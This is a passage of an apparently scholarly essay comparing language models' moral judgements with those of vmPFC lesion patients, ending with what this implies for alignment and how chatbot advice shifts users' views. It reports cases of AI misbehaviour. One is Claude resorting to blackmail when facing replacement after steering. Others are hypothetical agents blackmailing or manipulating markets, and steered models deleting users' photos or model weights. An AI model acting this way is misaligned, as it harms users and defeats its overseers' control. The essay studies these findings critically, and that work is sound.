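*How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* calls the lesion method only quasi-experimental, because brain damage isn't assigned at random and patients may have differed from other people before it. Careful matching helps. In *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues (2012) compared 20 alcohol-dependent patients with 20 healthy people of the same sex, age and years of education, using 50 dilemmas and a separate questionnaire on knowledge of moral norms. The patients gave more utilitarian responses, so even in a well-matched study, a higher rate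 of such responses doesn't show that a group has vmPFC lesions.

*Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* had a much larger sample than the Iowa study: 25 vmPFC patients, 15 people with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Participants chose between resting and making a physical effort to earn rewards for themselves or someone else. The vmPFC patients exerted less force for the other person than either comparison group did. But an average over vmPFC patients can hide opposite effects, because damage to the lateral part of the region made people more prosocial than patients with damage elsewhere, while medial damage made them antisocial.

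A lesion study of emotion also needs a measure of emotion that does not depend on the answers. Otherwise, researchers would infer a missing feeling from the yes answers and then use it to explain those same answers. Moretto's skin measurements provide such an independent measure. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* uses them, together with the lesion results, to conclude that emotions cause at least some moral judgements.

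### What a model study can supply

Good controls are easier to get with models than with patients. Researchers can copy a model, alter one part of the copy and give both versions the same questions. The two versions differ only in that part, whereas matched people always differ in other ways too.

Researchers can also damage a random part of a model for comparison. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, removing the ten "moral" attention heads took away 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between a model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct in 400 scenarios, while removing ten random heads took away only 1 to 3 per cent.

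A deficit confined to some tasks is harder to produce. The models relied on those ten heads just as much to judge rudeness, imprudence and poor reasoning, so removing them would be too broad a lesion for a comparison with vmPFC patients. In the same study, the researchers got a more selective effect by removing a direction in the model's activity that encoded whether a case was a moral one. In seven of eight models, this weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11 per cent and other verdicts by less or not at all. But that direction covers morality as a whole, whereas the patients' answers changed only on personal harm.

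The nearest substitute for skin conductance is probably the activity of an emotion vector. Anthropic's researchers measured their vectors just before the model began its reply, much as Moretto's team recorded skin responses before the answer. Messages about a threat, such as someone breaking into the user's home, increased the activity of the "afraid" vector.

An emotion vector would be a fair substitute for skin responses only under two conditions. First, in the unaltered model, a higher reading should go with more refusals, as stronger skin responses did in healthy people. Second, the reading must be independent of the lesion. If researchers subtract the "afraid" vector, activity along it necessarily falls, so they need a second measure built from different data.

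It is also unclear whose fear the vector would register. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found that directions for fear and negative emotion responded to suffering the model observed in the user, but not to harm aimed at the model. In the footbridge case, a high reading might reflect the fear felt by the man on the bridge, whereas a skin response comes from the person who is deciding.

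### What could stand in for the lesion

One possible comparison is with the base model, the version trained only to predict text. If the base model accepted pushing the man in the footbridge dilemma and the fine-tuned version refused, the refusal would probably come from safety training. But a base model has no chat format, so researchers can only give it text to continue.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) faced this problem when testing whether a gap between moral judgement and choices in OLMo-3, an open model, existed before fine-tuning. To treat the base and fine-tuned versions alike, the study had each complete plain text that listed the options and stopped just before the answer. Both versions showed the gap. Because this format measures chat models inaccurately, the paper presents the base model's result as a description, not a validated comparison.

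If fine-tuning adds a reluctance to harm, a base model is more like someone who has not yet acquired that reluctance than someone who has lost it. It may also be a better stand-in for healthy people than the chatbot is. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study that found that chatbot training makes models worse at imitating people, and that the effect grows with each generation.

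Removing part of a network is closer to an injury. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) defends this method for research on language. The paper argues that if disrupting a component causes errors like those of patients with damage to a particular brain region, the component probably performs computations related to that region's, and that it probably doesn't if the errors resemble no human deficit.

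In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) tested how far such resemblances go. Aphasia is a language impairment that brain damage can cause. In five models of about a billion parameters each, the researchers zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one component of one layer. They had another model score the output for 21 symptoms of aphasia, and compared the output with 6,000 texts from people with and without the condition.

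The damaged models showed every symptom, and some lesions resembled one type of human aphasia more than another. But the mix of symptoms, and which ones occurred together, differed greatly from what is seen in patients. Calling a model "vmPFC-like" because it accepts pushing one person to save others could hide a similar mismatch.

Removing weights can also put a network into states it never entered in training, so some of its odd behaviour may come from the disruption itself. But damaging a single layer of a seven-billion-parameter model caused no detectable symptoms. If researchers removed a fear direction and the model still refused to push, they could not conclude that fear was irrelevant, because the network may represent fear in several places.

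Tagliabue's team added a representation instead of removing one. They derived a "pain" vector by comparing sentences about pain with sentences about fear, anger and other controls. They then gave Qwen 2.5 models buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or the model's own. Unaltered models pressed them in 0 to 5 per cent of trials, while models steered or fine-tuned towards pain did so in 51 to 94 per cent. Random and fear vectors of the same strength had much weaker effects, and the largest steered model answered factual questions as accurately as before.

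This experiment has much of what a good lesion result needs: a large change in one kind of choice, an ability that stays intact, and control interventions. Tagliabue and colleagues think the vector mainly disrupts harm avoidance. But they added a representation of suffering, so the model could start to accept harm without having lost anything like a feeling.

### One answer, several causes

Even if a model gave exactly the patients' answers, the causes could differ, as they do among healthy people. For example, Gleichgerrcht and Young point out that people with more working memory accept personal harm more often.

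Similar moral judgments can have different causes, but researchers can still compare models with patients by using more tests. They faced the same ambiguity with the patients, and narrowed down the explanations by asking them to judge failed poisonings, seeing how they responded to unfair offers, and taking skin measurements. Each further test on which a model responds like the patients makes a coincidence less likely, and researchers can test the cause directly by altering the model.

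Another objection is that a model never had the feeling that vmPFC patients lost, so people injured in childhood may be the closer comparison. But *The neurobiology of moral sense* describes how damage before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. Lulla's team changed models' answers with a few dozen examples, so the childhood comparison doesn't fit how easily training changes a model.

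### Thirty reworded scenarios

Comparing models with patients also assumes that a model responds to what a scenario means. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They used 30 short scenarios from a 2023 study by Danica Dillion and others, in which GPT-3.5's moral ratings had correlated at 0.95 with people's. They altered a few words in each scenario, sometimes only a single letter, to change its meaning. In "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him", for example, "shame" became "shave".

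Each of 374 Americans was randomly assigned to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models, including Centaur, the version of Llama fine-tuned on psychology experiments, rated both sets ten times. The first three number columns in the table are correlations, and the last is the average change in rating between the two versions of a scenario.

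| Respondent | With people, original | With people, reworded | Own ratings, original with reworded | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

The models agreed almost perfectly with people on the original scenarios but far less on the reworded ones, because they changed their ratings too little. When shaming the elder was changed to shaving him, people's rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. When a campaign to free wrongly convicted prisoners was changed to one to free rightly convicted prisoners, people's rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's fell only from 3.86 to 3.81. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from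 similar wording, not similar meaning.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, reply that many of the new sentences made little sense. One was about rescuing "a tree from an injured kitten", and another was about an "elderly mosquito" who misses a lift. People found the reworded scenarios more confusing than the originals and disagreed more about them. The models' average error was 1.08 points larger on the reworded versions than on the originals. After the researchers adjusted for confusion and disagreement, the difference fell to 0.44 points and was no longer statistically reliable.

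That adjustment is weaker than it sounds. A comparison of only 30 pairs could easily miss a real difference, and people may disagree about a question because it is morally hard, not because it is unclear. The questions about shaving an elder and freeing guilty prisoners are also easy to understand.

Dillion's team has better evidence from a new set of 72 reworded scenarios that people found clear. Ratings by GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and Qwen3-32B correlated with those of 727 Americans at between 0.89 and 0.95. This makes it doubtful that models in general ignore meaning, though GPT-4o-mini had missed the difference between "shaming" and "shaving".

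The dispute matters because paired dilemmas depend on small changes of this kind. In process dissociation, for example, one dilemma involves animal experiments for a life-saving drug, and its pair involves the same experiments for a cosmetic. A model that missed the change and gave the same answers to both would get a U of zero, and would seem indifferent to outcomes when it had only misread the question.

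High correlations can also hide large differences, because a model can rank acts as people do and still rate every one more harshly. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two OpenAI models with 940 people, in which the ratings correlated highly but differed clearly in 52 of 60 situations. Some gap is inevitable, however. When Dillion and colleagues split their human sample in half, the two halves' averages for a scenario differed by 0.23 points. A gap between a model and people should count only if it is clearly larger than that.

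### Familiar dilemmas and repeated answers

The footbridge case appears in many textbooks and articles, often with the percentage of people who would push. A model may therefore repeat an answer it has learned instead of judging the case. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing of models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) call this data contamination and warn that it can hide a model's real traits.

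New scenarios reduce the problem, and results from Dillion's team suggest that models can judge cases they have not seen. But replacing the trolley with a runaway mine cart is not enough, because a model can easily recognise the original dilemma. New dilemmas need different settings, ways of doing harm and reasons for doing it.

If o3-mini answers the same question 100 times, the answers all come from one model and can't be treated as the answers of 100 participants. In Schröder's study, GPT-4o-mini rated shaking a baby until it suffers brain damage at −4 in every run, while people's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.61. If researchers count each run as a person, almost any difference will look statistically significant.

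Dillion's team found that repeated sampling was one of the worst ways to reproduce human disagreement. Models usually did better when the team asked them directly how people's answers would be distributed. But a prediction of other people's answers does not reveal the model's own verdict, and someone with psychopathy might predict those answers well too.

Researchers can treat each model as a single case, as neuropsychologists did with the patient H.M. They learned a great deal about memory from him because he could not form new memories after surgeons removed most of his hippocampus. Repeated runs of a model then measure that model's tendencies precisely, but a claim about models in general requires testing several models. Even models from different developers are not fully independent, since they learn from much of the same text.

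### Tests written for people

Ye and colleagues also raise the question of construct equivalence, which is whether a trait such as personality means the same thing in a model as in a person. When they use such words for models, they are only naming patterns of response and make no claim about a psychological state behind them. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* and concluded that researchers cannot apply human tests to models without adapting them.

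A model may well interpret a sacrificial dilemma differently from a person. A person who reads "Would you push the man?" can imagine doing it with their own hands. A chatbot may treat the question as a user's request for advice or permission. Its refusal would then reflect how it handles users rather than harm aversion.

Researchers can test whether a model's answers predict its other behavior. If dilemmas measure harm aversion in models, a model that refuses to push should also avoid direct harm when it advises users or carries out tasks. Questionnaires have sometimes failed this kind of test, as with ERNIE's cruelty scores.

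### Whether refusing harm requires a body

The embodiment argument for expecting patient-like answers depends on bodily feeling being the only possible cause of harm aversion. It holds that people refuse to push because their bodies react with alarm, so a model, which has no body, must lack harm aversion.

The patients are evidence against this extra premise. Those in Iowa refused every low-conflict harm despite their weak bodily responses, perhaps because they had learned the norms while their emotions were intact. A model hasn't learned norms that way, but it learns from writing and ratings by people who have. A reluctance to harm may need feeling to develop in the first place, but a system could then acquire it from others without feeling anything itself.

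Models' behaviour supports this view. The unaltered Qwen models almost never pressed a harmful button, although they have no body. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly keep to moral rules more firmly than the same companies' older ones. Neither the older nor the newer models have bodies, so lacking one cannot explain the difference. Changes in training are a more likely explanation, though newer models are also more capable.

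A trained disposition functions like feeling only if it responds to harm in unfamiliar cases. GPT-4o-mini rated shaving an elder harshly, which looks more like a reaction to words that often accompany harm. People can be wrongly alarmed too, but in this case they recognized that the elder was being shaved.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether morality requires feeling. David Hume held that reason alone cannot move anyone to act and that moral distinctions come from sentiment. Immanuel Kant imagined a man whose own sorrows have left him without sympathy but who still helps others out of duty, and thought this gave his act genuine moral worth. The vmPFC patients give Hume some support, because they generally know the norms, yet those in the effort study worked less hard for someone else.

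On Kant's view, a lack of feeling would not by itself stop a model from being a moral agent. But the man in Kant's example, who helps others without feeling sympathy, does so because he recognises a duty, and a model can be trained to refuse without recognising one. This difference matters for whether a model deserves moral credit, but much less for comparing behaviour, where the only question is whether the habit of refusing has the same effects as people's aversion.

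*Scales and Hedges in a Logic with Analogous Semantics* (2022) proposes a middle course, in which a machine that could represent other people's fear would hold back from harming them. The paper takes autistic people as its model and raises the objection that such a machine might answer trolley dilemmas oddly. A more basic difficulty is that, by the paper's own account, autistic people feel distress when others suffer, whereas the machine would only represent the fear. People with psychopathy can often work out what others feel, but that knowledge alone does not reliably keep them from harming people.

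### A fair test

A fair test would compare differences instead of raw acceptance rates. Researchers would measure how vmPFC patients differ from people of the same age, sex, education and language, and how an altered model differs from its unaltered copy. All respondents would judge the same scenarios, worded identically. A commercial chatbot has no copy with a known alteration, so testing it could show only that its answers resemble the patients'.

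The scenarios should be new and include non-moral choices, impersonal dilemmas, and both high-conflict and low-conflict personal dilemmas. Some should come in congruent and incongruent pairs. People should rate how clear each scenario is before anyone uses it. GPT-5 could help with a first screening, since its estimates of how confusing people would find a scenario correlated at 0.81 with people's own ratings.

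Researchers can separate a moral verdict from a preference for inaction by reversing what happens by default. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this for 218 scenarios. In one, a friend can kill a badly injured deer to end its pain. In the first version, the respondent decides whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the respondent decides whether to stop them. A respondent who says no both times has chosen inaction regardless of what happens to the deer.

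The eight models did this in 6 per cent (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 55 per cent (Gemma 3 12B) of scenarios, and larger models did it less than smaller ones of the same family. Lee and colleagues had selected scenarios on which models playing different moral philosophers disagreed. The average rate was 30 per cent on these scenarios but about 12 per cent on scenarios outside the selection, so such figures depend heavily on the choice of scenarios.

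But in both versions of the deer scenario, "no" means doing nothing, so the design cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from the habit of answering "no" that Cheung's team found. A fair test needs to phrase the question two ways for each version, so that "no" means doing nothing in one phrasing and acting in the other. Suppose five people are trapped in a flooding mine, and a pump would save them but kill a technician inside its intake. The pump is off in the first two columns of the table and about to start by itself in the last two.

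| Respondent | Start it? | Leave it off? | Stop it? | Let it start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the five first | yes | no | no | yes |
| Puts the technician first | no | yes | yes | no |
| Avoids acting | no | yes | no | yes |
| Always says no | no | no | no | no |

Someone who objects only to killing by their own act would give the same answers as the respondent who avoids acting. To tell them apart, researchers can ask the same four questions about a pump that would hurt nobody. Only a general reluctance to act should affect those answers. Reversing the default is harder when the harm is personal, because someone else must then be about to push the victim, and people may feel less responsible for stopping a colleague than for not pushing anyone themselves.

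The test should also include stories about failed and accidental poisonings, because they allow a more specific prediction than the dilemmas do. An altered model that matched the patients would judge the failed poisoner more leniently than before, but its judgment of the accidental one would not change.

Researchers should weaken each candidate emotion vector by several different amounts and do the same to random vectors as controls. They should repeat this in models from different developers, and count each model and each patient as one case. With 25 patients, as in the effort study, they could publish each person's profile beside each model's and see whether an altered model falls within the range of real patients or matches only their average.

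## What follows for aligning models with human values

Some researchers expect a machine without feelings to behave like a person with psychopathy, even if it answers moral questions well. If they are right, a model's refusal to push the man off the footbridge should not reassure us, since people with psychopathic traits often give ordinary answers too.

### Reading feelings without sharing them

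A person who shares other people's pain has a reason not to cause it. Someone who can work out what others feel without sharing it lacks that reason and also knows which hopes and fears to exploit. *Direct and indirect effects of interpersonal callousness on aggression* (2025) cites several studies in which psychopathic people understood others' emotions fairly well and used this skill to manipulate and deceive. Language models also seem able to work out what people feel, presumably without sharing it. In Williams and Rosman's tests, GPT-4o judged what people would feel more accurately than psychology students did.

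*"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* (Nerantzi, 2025) compares AI agents, which can pursue goals, with "subclinical" psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but not impulsive, and who often succeed in business. Both are good at finding ways to achieve a goal, and neither is restrained by guilt or compassion. An agent told to win at chess might blackmail its opponent, and an agent told to maximise profits might manipulate the market.

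*Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, a University of Southern California feature by Crable, uses "sociopath" for much the same kind of person. Crable writes that human sociopaths at least fear what might happen to themselves, while a machine has no pain or death to fear. The article also quotes the psychologist Jonas Kaplan, who points out that a model flexible enough to be useful in ways nobody anticipated can also do harm nobody anticipated. Developers cannot write a rule for every such harm, but sympathy for the victim might work even where no rule applies. Because the worry is about new situations, good answers to old dilemmas do little to remove it.

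The neuroscientist Michael Graziano made a similar argument in a 2023 newspaper essay, quoted by Futurism: "A sociopathic machine that can make consequential decisions would be powerfully dangerous." According to PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, a summary of a podcast interview, he thinks developers are building such machines now and that conscious AI would be the safer choice.

Antonio Damasio, who developed the somatic marker hypothesis, proposes a more specific remedy. As Crable describes it, a machine would have internal variables that represent its own health, and it would try to keep them in balance. Harmful acts would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) describes a related proposal from 2023 that AI needs an artificial empathy based on vulnerability, the capacity to suffer, to avoid becoming antisocial.

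But a machine with something to lose also has a reason to protect itself. Crable warns that threatening a model with shutdown could teach it to evade detection, and built-in vulnerability might do the same. In Anthropic's experiment, strengthening the "desperate" vector made Claude more likely to resort to blackmail when it faced replacement. In Tagliabue's study, steering models towards pain made them press more harmful buttons. These results show that a representation of distress does not by itself make a model kinder, but neither experiment tested Damasio's design, which is meant to tie the machine's own health to how it treats others.

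### How much harm missing empathy explains

People with less empathy are only slightly more aggressive on average, although the comparison with psychopathy assumes that a lack of shared feeling makes people dangerous. *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (2014) combined 106 results on adults from the community, universities and the criminal justice system, and found an average correlation of −0.11, which means differences in empathy account for about 1 per cent of the variation in aggression. The correlation was −0.20 for verbal aggression, −0.12 for physical and −0.09 for sexual aggression.

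A second meta-analysis suggests that offending is linked more closely to reading feelings badly than to failing to share them. *The relation between empathy and offending* (Van Langen, Wissink and colleagues, 2014) pooled 38 studies with 6,631 participants. Offenders scored 0.43 standard deviations lower than other people in cognitive empathy but only 0.19 lower in affective empathy. On these figures, a model that reads people well has more of the kind of empathy that offenders most clearly lack.

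Studies of empathy and aggression in people offer less reassurance about AI than they seem to. Most offenders do not have psychopathy, and poor perspective-taking goes mainly with hot-tempered aggression, whereas the worry about AI is calm manipulation. Many of the studies also relied on people's own reports of their empathy. All of them compared people who have more empathy with people who have less, so the results may not apply to a model that has none, particularly if it also lacks the shame and fear of prison that may restrain people with little sympathy.

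Examples of models misbehaving do not show that a lack of feeling is the cause either. Crable quotes Roshni Lulla, who says that a model trained to call Paris the capital of Germany began making racist remarks and talking about killing humans. This is a good reason to worry about training, but the model presumably had no more feeling before it learned the wrong answer than afterwards, so a lack of feeling cannot explain the change.

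The analogy also leaves out the people who build the machine. *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence*, a philosopher's article in The Conversation, accepts that AI resembles the popular idea of a psychopath but notes that designers give a system its purposes. Some designers use simulated empathy to get customers to pay for a premium version. In that case the company is callous, and it isn't clear that giving the machine real feelings would help, since the company could use those too. Nerantzi's chess player is a harder case, because its designers chose the goal but it came up with the blackmail by itself.

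### Restraint without sympathy

Rules, habits and training might restrain a machine that lacks sympathy. In *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, Kennett argues that if a lack of empathy explained why psychopathic people disregard morality, autistic people should disregard it too, since researchers also attribute a lack of empathy to them. Yet many autistic people have a strong sense of duty. Kennett takes this to favour Kant's view that a person can act morally out of respect for reasons.

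The two groups in the example may lack different things, which weakens it. Autistic people mostly have difficulty working out what someone feels, but many are distressed when they see someone suffering. The vmPFC patients are a better example, since learned norms apparently led them to reject every low-conflict harm.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added invented documents to a model's training text that showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. The resulting model scored lower on psychopathy and Machiavellianism than one trained without them. A model trained on filtered text scored worse on such traits than the unfiltered one, probably because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave and answered closer to chance. The researchers caution that the added documents may have only a narrow effect on personality in general. Questionnaire scores are also poor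 evidence of how a model will behave.

Training may also be a fragile restraint, since a learned habit of refusing harm can be real and still be easy to remove. Lulla's team cut harm aversion sharply with a few dozen examples. In Crable's article, Lulla says that a little prompting readily gives chatbots a dark personality, but strongly prosocial prompts leave them "kind of neutral".

Empathy has its own defects as a restraint. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in Guernica's *The Trouble with Empathy* that empathy focuses attention on one individual, which makes people care more about a girl stuck in a well than about climate change. It also favours people who are familiar or belong to the same group. Bloom still wants people to be kind and compassionate, but to reason about whom to help.

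Bloom also co-wrote *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024). The team gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic empathy experiments, and it expressed as much empathy for strangers and for different ethnic or religious groups as for anyone else. People in such experiments often give unfair priority to someone they have just sympathised with, but ChatGPT declined to. These were informal tests of what the chatbot wrote, and Inzlicht and colleagues warn that unconditional sympathy could encourage harmful behaviour, for instance by validating a user's wish to exploit a partner.

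So feeling is probably not necessary for restraint, and the distressed refusals of the South African amygdala patients suggest that it isn't enough for good judgement either. Kaplan's point about unforeseen situations still applies to any restraint that a model learned from examples.

### What a model calls right and what it does

People can know the right answer and still fail to act on it. Nerantzi retells the case of Elliot, a businessman whom Damasio studied after a tumour and its removal had damaged his frontal lobe. Elliot became emotionally numb, took irrational risks and could hardly settle on a date for a doctor's appointment. Damasio thought that Elliot's cold reasoning kept him from giving different values to different options. Offenders with psychopathy give nearly normal answers to moral dilemmas but have committed serious crimes. Some research has linked dilemma answers to real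 decisions, but a normal answer is weak evidence of good behaviour.

Elliot is also a poor model for the "amoral calculator". He lost his feelings and became worse at pursuing his own goals, whereas AI agents can complete long tasks. If these agents resemble anyone in Nerantzi's comparison, it is the successful psychopath rather than the patient.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) looked for a similar split in models. In each scenario, someone witnesses a crime committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The violent crimes ranged from a shove in a hallway to a beating that put the victim in hospital, and fraud and burglary had similar scales. Six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, answered one of three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, or "Do you report it?"

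All six models nearly always judged that reporting the culprit was right, with median rates above 90 per cent. They predicted that people would report much less often, especially when the culprit was close to the witness. For a burglary by the witness's best friend, o3-mini judged reporting right because justice matters more than friendship, but predicted that people would stay silent out of loyalty. When asked what they themselves would do, the models mostly chose the option they had judged right.

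The researchers regard this as a fault, because the models can describe the pull of loyalty but it doesn't affect their own decisions. It could equally be a virtue if reporting is right. The third question measures only a stated intention, since a chatbot has no best friend whose crime it could report. A model that has learned to give approved answers will give one to "Do you report it?" as readily as to "Is it right?" Tassy's French students with psychopathic traits were more revealing, because their stated choices differed from their judgements. We can infer little about how models would act from the lack of such a gap.

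In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) came closer to measuring how models act by making the moral issue less obvious. They used 100 everyday dilemmas, each about one person whom the chosen option would help or hurt. Some prompts stated the gender and ethnic or religious group of the possible people outright, such as "woman, Hispanic". Others gave the same facts only as the solution to a logic puzzle. A model that treats people fairly should decide the same way in both cases.

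On average, hiding the labels in hard puzzles raised the rate at which models turned against the person's interests by 4.4 percentage points, but raised the rate at which they turned in the person's favour by only 0.9 points. These averages cover 13 of the 14 models Shafiei's team tested, because the other declined to answer more than 90 per cent of the time. The models nearly always solved the puzzles, and the shift remained when the analysis included only correct solutions, so confusion about who was who does not explain it. Shafiei and colleagues call the pattern "performative compliance" and attribute it to safety training that teaches a model to be careful when a prompt looks like a fairness test.

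The effect is modest and uneven. Larger commercial models generally shifted less than small open ones, but GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B and the small GPT-OSS 20B became more favourable to the person when the labels were removed. A decision counted as "harmful" may still have been right, because the raters marked only which option was better for the person described, and in some dilemmas that person had behaved badly. Still, the study shows that an irrelevant change in presentation altered how often the models decided in that person's favour.

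This makes Inzlicht's informal results less reassuring, since ChatGPT was even-handed in response to prompts that named the groups. The footbridge dilemma is also easy to recognize as a moral test, so a model's refusal there may be less informative than a refusal elsewhere. A better test would hide a comparable harm in an ordinary request, such as one for a hospital schedule that puts well-insured patients ahead of sicker ones.

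### Which answers to aim for

Even if developers could make a model answer sacrificial dilemmas however they liked, matching the average human answer would require choosing among several averages. Acceptance of pushing varied widely between the countries in Awad's survey, so a model that followed the local majority could approve of the push in one country and condemn it in another. What people call right also differs from what they do and from what they expect. A model trained to match what people do when a friend commits a burglary might advise its users to keep quiet.

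Matching people's moral judgments would also copy their errors. It would reduce chatbots' omission bias to the human level, but it would also build in that much bias. *In View of Ourselves* (Schieman, 2022), a work on what neuroscience can offer machine ethics, warns against building machines so faithful to human biology that they share human moral failings. The same warning applies to building models that match human answers.

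A more attractive target is the answer people would give after learning the facts and hearing the arguments. One reason to prefer it, given in *Not just for therapy chatbots*, is that human values are still developing. A model fitted to today's answers could preserve mistakes that people would later want to correct. The essay argues that compassion, with an emotional component, is part of what would allow an AI to keep developing morally.

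Philosophers have considered the footbridge case for decades and still disagree, so there is no settled answer to align a model with. The answer people reach also depends on how they reflect, since human groups are more willing after discussion to sacrifice some people to save others than their members are alone. Process dissociation and the CNI model can help researchers explain why an answer changed, but not determine whether the new answer is better.

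A third possibility is for models to decline to judge. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, suggest that chatbots should not take moral stances, because chatbots are not moral agents. They would ideally have a chatbot set out the arguments on both sides and add a caveat, but they admit that this is easy for the trolley problem and hard for anything else. Everyday dilemmas come in many forms, so a chatbot may fail to recognise one, and its user would not notice. Users can also talk a chatbot out of its restrictions.

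Declining to decide a dilemma works worst for agents. A chatbot can tell a user that the choice is theirs, but a program that schedules operations has to put some patient first, and if it declines, the patients stay in their existing order. Refusing to decide then amounts to choosing the default, which is a form of omission bias.

Setting out both sides seems the best of the three for advising individuals when people reasonably disagree, as they do about the footbridge. But it would be strange in the low-conflict dilemmas. Someone who asks whether to abandon a baby for convenience should get a plain no. When a model acts as an agent, developers have to choose a policy and defend it. Whatever the target, they can at least require that a model's answer not depend on irrelevant wording. Consistency does not make an answer right, but o3-mini's verdict on pushing changed from run to run, so it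 would give opposite advice to users who asked the same question.

### How advice from models changes people's answers

Inconsistent advice matters because people follow it. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel's team asked it the trolley question. Its answers sometimes supported sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes opposed it, depending on small changes in wording. The researchers kept three answers on each side and showed one to each of 1,851 Americans, who then judged either the switch or the footbridge case. Half of the conditions attributed the answer to ChatGPT, and the other half only to "a moral advisor".

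The advice changed people's judgements in both cases, and in the footbridge case it reversed the majority view. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference. Yet 80 per cent of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice, while they thought only 67 per cent of the others would have.

The analysis covered only the 767 people who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was, as planned in advance. Leaving out the rest probably makes the effect look larger than it would be among people who skim, although people who seek a chatbot's advice are likely to read it. The experiment used an early version of ChatGPT that is long obsolete, so the study is now most useful as evidence about people. Krügel and colleagues recommend teaching users to ask a chatbot for counterarguments, since disclosure alone did not protect them.

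More recent work tested the effect of whole conversations and whether it lasts. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (April 2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two chatbots by giving GPT-4o either deontological or utilitarian principles. In the first experiment, 124 participants answered 20 congruent and incongruent dilemmas alone, discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots a week later, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. The second experiment had 274 American participants, some of whom did not talk to a chatbot.

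The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations. Each row compares the group named first with the group named second.

| Comparison | Harm aversion (D) | Concern for outcomes (U) |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological against utilitarian chatbot, during the discussions | +0.90 | −0.98 |
| The same groups two weeks later | +0.53 | −0.73 |
| Deontological chatbot against none | +0.77 | −0.75 |
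| Utilitarian chatbot against none | −0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

These effects are large. In the first experiment, each chatbot raised only the tendency that matched its principles. In the second, the deontological chatbot also lowered the utilitarian tendency (U). The process-dissociation formulas would produce this drop if people simply refused more of the incongruent harms.

Lyu's team concludes from the two-week results that participants had internalised the arguments. That may be too strong, because the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas that participants had discussed at length, and they could have remembered what they decided about each one. Testing them on new dilemmas would have shown whether their outlook had changed or they were just remembering their earlier decisions.

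In the second experiment, after the dilemmas, participants also rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including abortion freedom, mandatory vaccination, gun restrictions and harsher interrogation of terrorists. People whose D had risen after talking to the deontological chatbot were less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies and agreed less with ten of them. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect, perhaps because people who attend to consequences still disagree about what a policy's consequences will be.

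The list mixed left-wing and right-wing causes, so the chatbot had not moved people towards a party. Lyu and colleagues attribute the result to omission bias. Supporting a new policy means taking part in a change that might do wrong, while opposing it leaves things as they are. However, the researchers estimated these indirect effects from the link between D and the ratings. They did not vary D separately, so something else about the conversations could have produced part of the link.

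Ordinary chatbots probably influence people less than a chatbot that presses one moral theory through 20 conversations in a row, but they reach far more people. Many of them lean the same way, against pushing and towards inaction, and Krügel's participants mostly failed to notice that advice had changed their minds. Lyu's team asks who should decide which principles a model promotes, and whether a model should instead adapt to each user's own. Adapting would avoid imposing a single view, but it comes close to sycophancy and would give callous users callous advice.

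The influence also complicates the choice of target. Developers can survey the public for the average answer or convene a panel for a considered one, but either way they will increasingly be asking people who have already discussed such questions with a chatbot. If chatbots have made these people more reluctant to act, a model trained on their answers will learn that reluctance as a human value. Researchers could limit the problem by keeping surveys from before chatbots were common, such as Awad's, and by recording how much advice later respondents have had from models.
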